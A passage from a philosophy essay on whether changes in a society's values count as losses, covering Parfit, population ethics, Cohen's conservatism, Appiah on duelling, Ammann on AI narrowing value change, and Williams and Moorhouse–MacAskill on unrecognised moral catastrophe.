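The simplest reply to the non-identity problem is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Parfit proposed that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. By this principle, the town's change is an impersonal loss of 5 points per person across 1,000 people.

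A change of values also affects how many people there are. Suppose the town without churches attracts more families and has 1,100 descendants, with an average welfare of 70. If the churches had survived, there would have been 1,000 descendants with an average welfare of 75. Losing the churches then lowers average welfare but raises total welfare from 75,000 to 77,000.

Judging a population by its total welfare and judging it by its average welfare both have consequences that most people reject. If only the total matters, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. If only the average matters, it would be wrong to have a very happy child in a world where everyone else was even happier. Larry Temkin and others therefore want to count welfare alongside fairness, equality and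 human flourishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has worked out how to weigh these values against each other, so we can't tell what such a theory would imply.

Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that we cannot avoid these paradoxes by returning to the view that only effects on particular people matter. He uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two to try to show that such views either face versions of the same problems or are less about particular people than they seem.

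Impersonal loss is the most promising account of what happens after the granddaughter's generation. But in the example, the churchgoing town scored 75 and the other town 70, with no explanation of who chose the numbers. A descendant might say that the churches also made people feel guilty about harmless pleasures, and reverse the scores.

### The nobleman and his later self

Parfit also described a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of the later man as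 someone else.

In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thought she could reasonably feel still bound, because she had made her promise to the young man and the older one couldn't release her from it.

Most readers side with the young man, but that may be because they like his ideals. Suppose instead that in his youth he had believed peasants were born to serve and, foreseeing that he might become soft-hearted, had made his wife promise never to let him give anything away. Few people would want her to keep that promise, so a value is not the right one to judge by just because it came first.

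In 1861, the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment to reassure the slave states. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery, and the amendment was written to prevent any later change on the matter. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

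Judging by the later values has the opposite fault. People who judge the past by their own values will see steady progress even if values have drifted at random, because earlier generations shared fewer of those values. The people in *Brave New World*, for example, think that their ancestors lived badly.

### Whether later generations can be mistaken

Whether there is a better standard than the earlier or the later values depends partly on what moral claims are. Suppose the old committee at the invented hospital thought every family deserved a hearing, and the present staff think this is nonsense.

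Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If families do deserve a hearing, the staff have lost a true moral belief, and that is a loss even if every living person agrees with the staff. But realism could be true and the committee still mistaken, in which case the hospital has gained by losing a false belief.

A relativist holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, usually that of a society. She can say that the change was a loss by the committee's standard and a gain by the staff's, but not that either standard is correct. She can still criticise the staff by their own standard. If they care about treating patients equally and would be horrified to learn that the software gives low ranks to people who live alone, they are making a mistake they would recognise themselves.

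Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and do not describe facts. They can still sincerely call an unnoticed loss of values a loss, even after attitudes have changed. An expressivist who values hearings can disapprove now of a future in which nobody holds them, even if nobody there minds. Simon Blackburn has argued that expressivists can say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because they are expressing their present attitude to that situation.

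An expressivist can see how other people's values might be mistaken, even their deepest ones, but she has more difficulty saying that she might be wrong herself. Blackburn's answer is roughly that she might abandon her view if she were better informed or more sensitive. Andy Egan objected that this doesn't cover values so deep that no such improvement would shake them.

All three views allow someone to call the hospital's change a loss, though they differ on what makes the claim correct. None of them settles whether the change was a loss. People can often argue about lost values without first agreeing on a theory of morality, because both sides already care about loneliness, unfair treatment or avoidable deaths.

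### Reasons to keep what already exists

The town might gain welfare overall and still have lost something. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. He objected to replacing them merely because something more valuable was available. If a town replaced a beautiful chapel with a slightly more beautiful one, total beauty would rise, but in Cohen's view the town would still have had a reason to keep the original.

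Cohen thought a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason, and he did not want to conserve injustice. The hypothetical hospital's software saves lives, which is probably enough to justify replacing the committee. But Cohen's view explains how a doctor could approve of the decision and still regret it without contradicting herself.

It might also be a sophisticated excuse for status quo bias. In one experiment, people who had just been given a mug asked for about twice as much to sell it as others would pay to buy one. One test for this bias is to ask whether people would acquire the thing if they didn't already have it. If a hospital's staff would not hire a chaplain had they never had one, they may be attached to their current chaplain only because she is already there.

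Jacob Nebel argues that such attachment can be rational. If Cohen is right, we have a reason to preserve an existing thing of value that does not apply to a merely possible one, so one can consistently keep a chaplain one would not have hired. This also weakens the argument that people refuse Nozick's experience machine only out of status quo bias, since preferring the life one already has may not be a mistake.

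Conservatism of this kind protects whatever exists now. It gave the town a reason to keep its churches when they were emptying, but two generations later it gives the town the same reason to keep the football club that meets in the old church hall. It is therefore a better argument against losing a value than for bringing one back. It also applies only to things that have value, such as a building, a friendship or a way of settling disputes, so someone has to show that the lost thing had value.

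### Values that deserved to go

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then British prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had accused him in print of dishonesty. Duelling was illegal and Christian teaching condemned it, but a gentleman who refused a challenge risked disgrace. Within about a generation, British gentlemen had stopped duelling.

In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that duelling ended because it began to look ridiculous, so that a practice meant to protect a gentleman's honour started to damage it. He doesn't think new arguments ended it, since the arguments against duelling had been familiar for centuries.

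An Englishman born in 1900 probably never felt that an insult obliged him to risk his life in a duel. He had lost a value that his great-grandfather might have died for, and he probably didn't miss it. Few people would say that this loss harmed him. Anything admirable in the duellist's willingness to answer for his words could survive without duelling. Appiah wants to redirect people's concern for honour to better purposes rather than abolish it.

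An argument that counts every value as a loss when it disappears because the young did not learn to feel its importance is too broad. It would include the honour of duellists, chastity enforced by disgrace, and belief in the natural authority of husbands over wives, which all disappeared partly for that reason. The case for preserving old values can sound persuasive because its defenders choose examples such as prayer and the care of the sick.

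### When blocking change does wrong

Nora Ammann, who writes about the effects of AI on human values, suggests judging a change by how it comes about. A student who takes up music hoping to learn to love it is directing a change in her own values. Ammann calls such changes legitimate and argues that a society that systematically prevents them wrongs its members. One of her reasons, drawn from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been mistaken about what is right or valuable, so they should protect their freedom to change their minds.

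Software could take away this freedom without removing any value people already have. In one of Ammann's examples, a company uses AI to sort job applications by fixed criteria. A human reader might come across an unusual candidate and realise the company had been looking for the wrong qualities. The AI is better at applying the criteria, so it is less likely to reveal what is wrong with them. In another example, a man asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant relies on his existing tastes, he is less likely to find something he would have learned to love.

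In such cases the man's values would stay the same when they might have improved. This would be at least as hard to notice as a loss, because nobody could show him the hobby he never discovered, and his earlier values would be no different from his present ones.

Judging a change by its process avoids having to choose between earlier and later values, but the process can be a poor guide to whether the change was good. British gentlemen gave up duelling largely because of fashion and ridicule rather than free reflection, yet the change was good. Free and careful reflection can also lead people to a worse view. The test is most useful for finding changes that deserve a second look, such as those that happened because a company wanted faster decisions.

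It is also hard to apply to cohort replacement. A child doesn't direct her own upbringing, whether or not her parents teach her to pray. At most, they can leave her able to question what they taught her.

### Wrongs that nobody recognises

A society that never questions its values may be doing serious harm without knowing it. Evan Williams, who assumes moral realism, gives two arguments that our society is probably doing so. One is that nearly every earlier society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought were right, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

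His other argument relies on arithmetic. Suppose we are 95 percent confident that we are not making a catastrophic mistake about abortion, equally confident about prisons, and so on for 15 independent issues. The chance that we are avoiding such a mistake on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent. We are therefore more likely than not to be making a catastrophic mistake about at least one.

The result depends heavily on how the possible mistakes are related. If they exclude each other, as punishing criminals too harshly excludes punishing them too leniently, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 54 to 75 percent. If they all stem from a single error in our outlook, the chance could be as low as 5 percent. That would still be a serious risk, because Williams means wrongs on the scale of a million victims a year.

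Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) extend the worry to the future in *No Easy Eutopia*. They imagine a world of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war and hardly any suffering, and argue that it could still fall far short of the best future within reach. It might mistreat digital minds, for example, or contain beings who live in constant bliss without knowledge or friendship. Its inhabitants could be content anyway, having engineered themselves and their children to be satisfied with much less than they could have had.

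They suggest that the value of a future may depend on several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.82 but a value of only 0.1. If the scores are random, three-quarters of futures have a value below 0.035.

This result depends on multiplying the factors. Someone who thinks a good life with little freedom is still mostly good would add or average them, and put the same future at 0.82. Falling short of the best possible future is also different from losing something, because the people in that future may never have had what they lack. Moorhouse himself warns, in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, against thinking of a world that achieves a tiny fraction of the possible value as barren. Our own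 world might achieve only a tiny fraction even if all its suffering were removed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also list what various moral outlooks would regard as a catastrophe today. Most religious views would include the widespread erosion of spiritual values, environmentalists would include the destruction of species, and cosmopolitans would include the millions of children who die of preventable diseases. These outlooks can't all be right, and a policy that satisfied people who hold one might horrify people who hold another.

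Because nobody knows which moral mistakes we are making, Evan Williams recommends that societies prepare to correct any they find. He wants them to speed up moral and scientific inquiry, save resources for expensive reforms and avoid laws that are hard to repeal. People who disagree about old values therefore have a common reason to worry about moral deskilling, because a society whose members can no longer argue about right and wrong will have more trouble finding its mistakes, whether its values have become better or worse.

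Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society determined to avoid moral error might become overbearing and stifle the freedom that progress requires. Williams would consider giving up some privacy and some medical care for the elderly to speed up inquiry, but admits that these measures might themselves be wrongs that later generations have to reverse.

One of his milder suggestions is that laws should expire unless people who have lived under them vote to keep them. The invented hospital could apply this rule to its ranking software, which would stop every five years unless the staff renewed it. Someone would have to explain to them why the patient at the top of the list deserves the bed.
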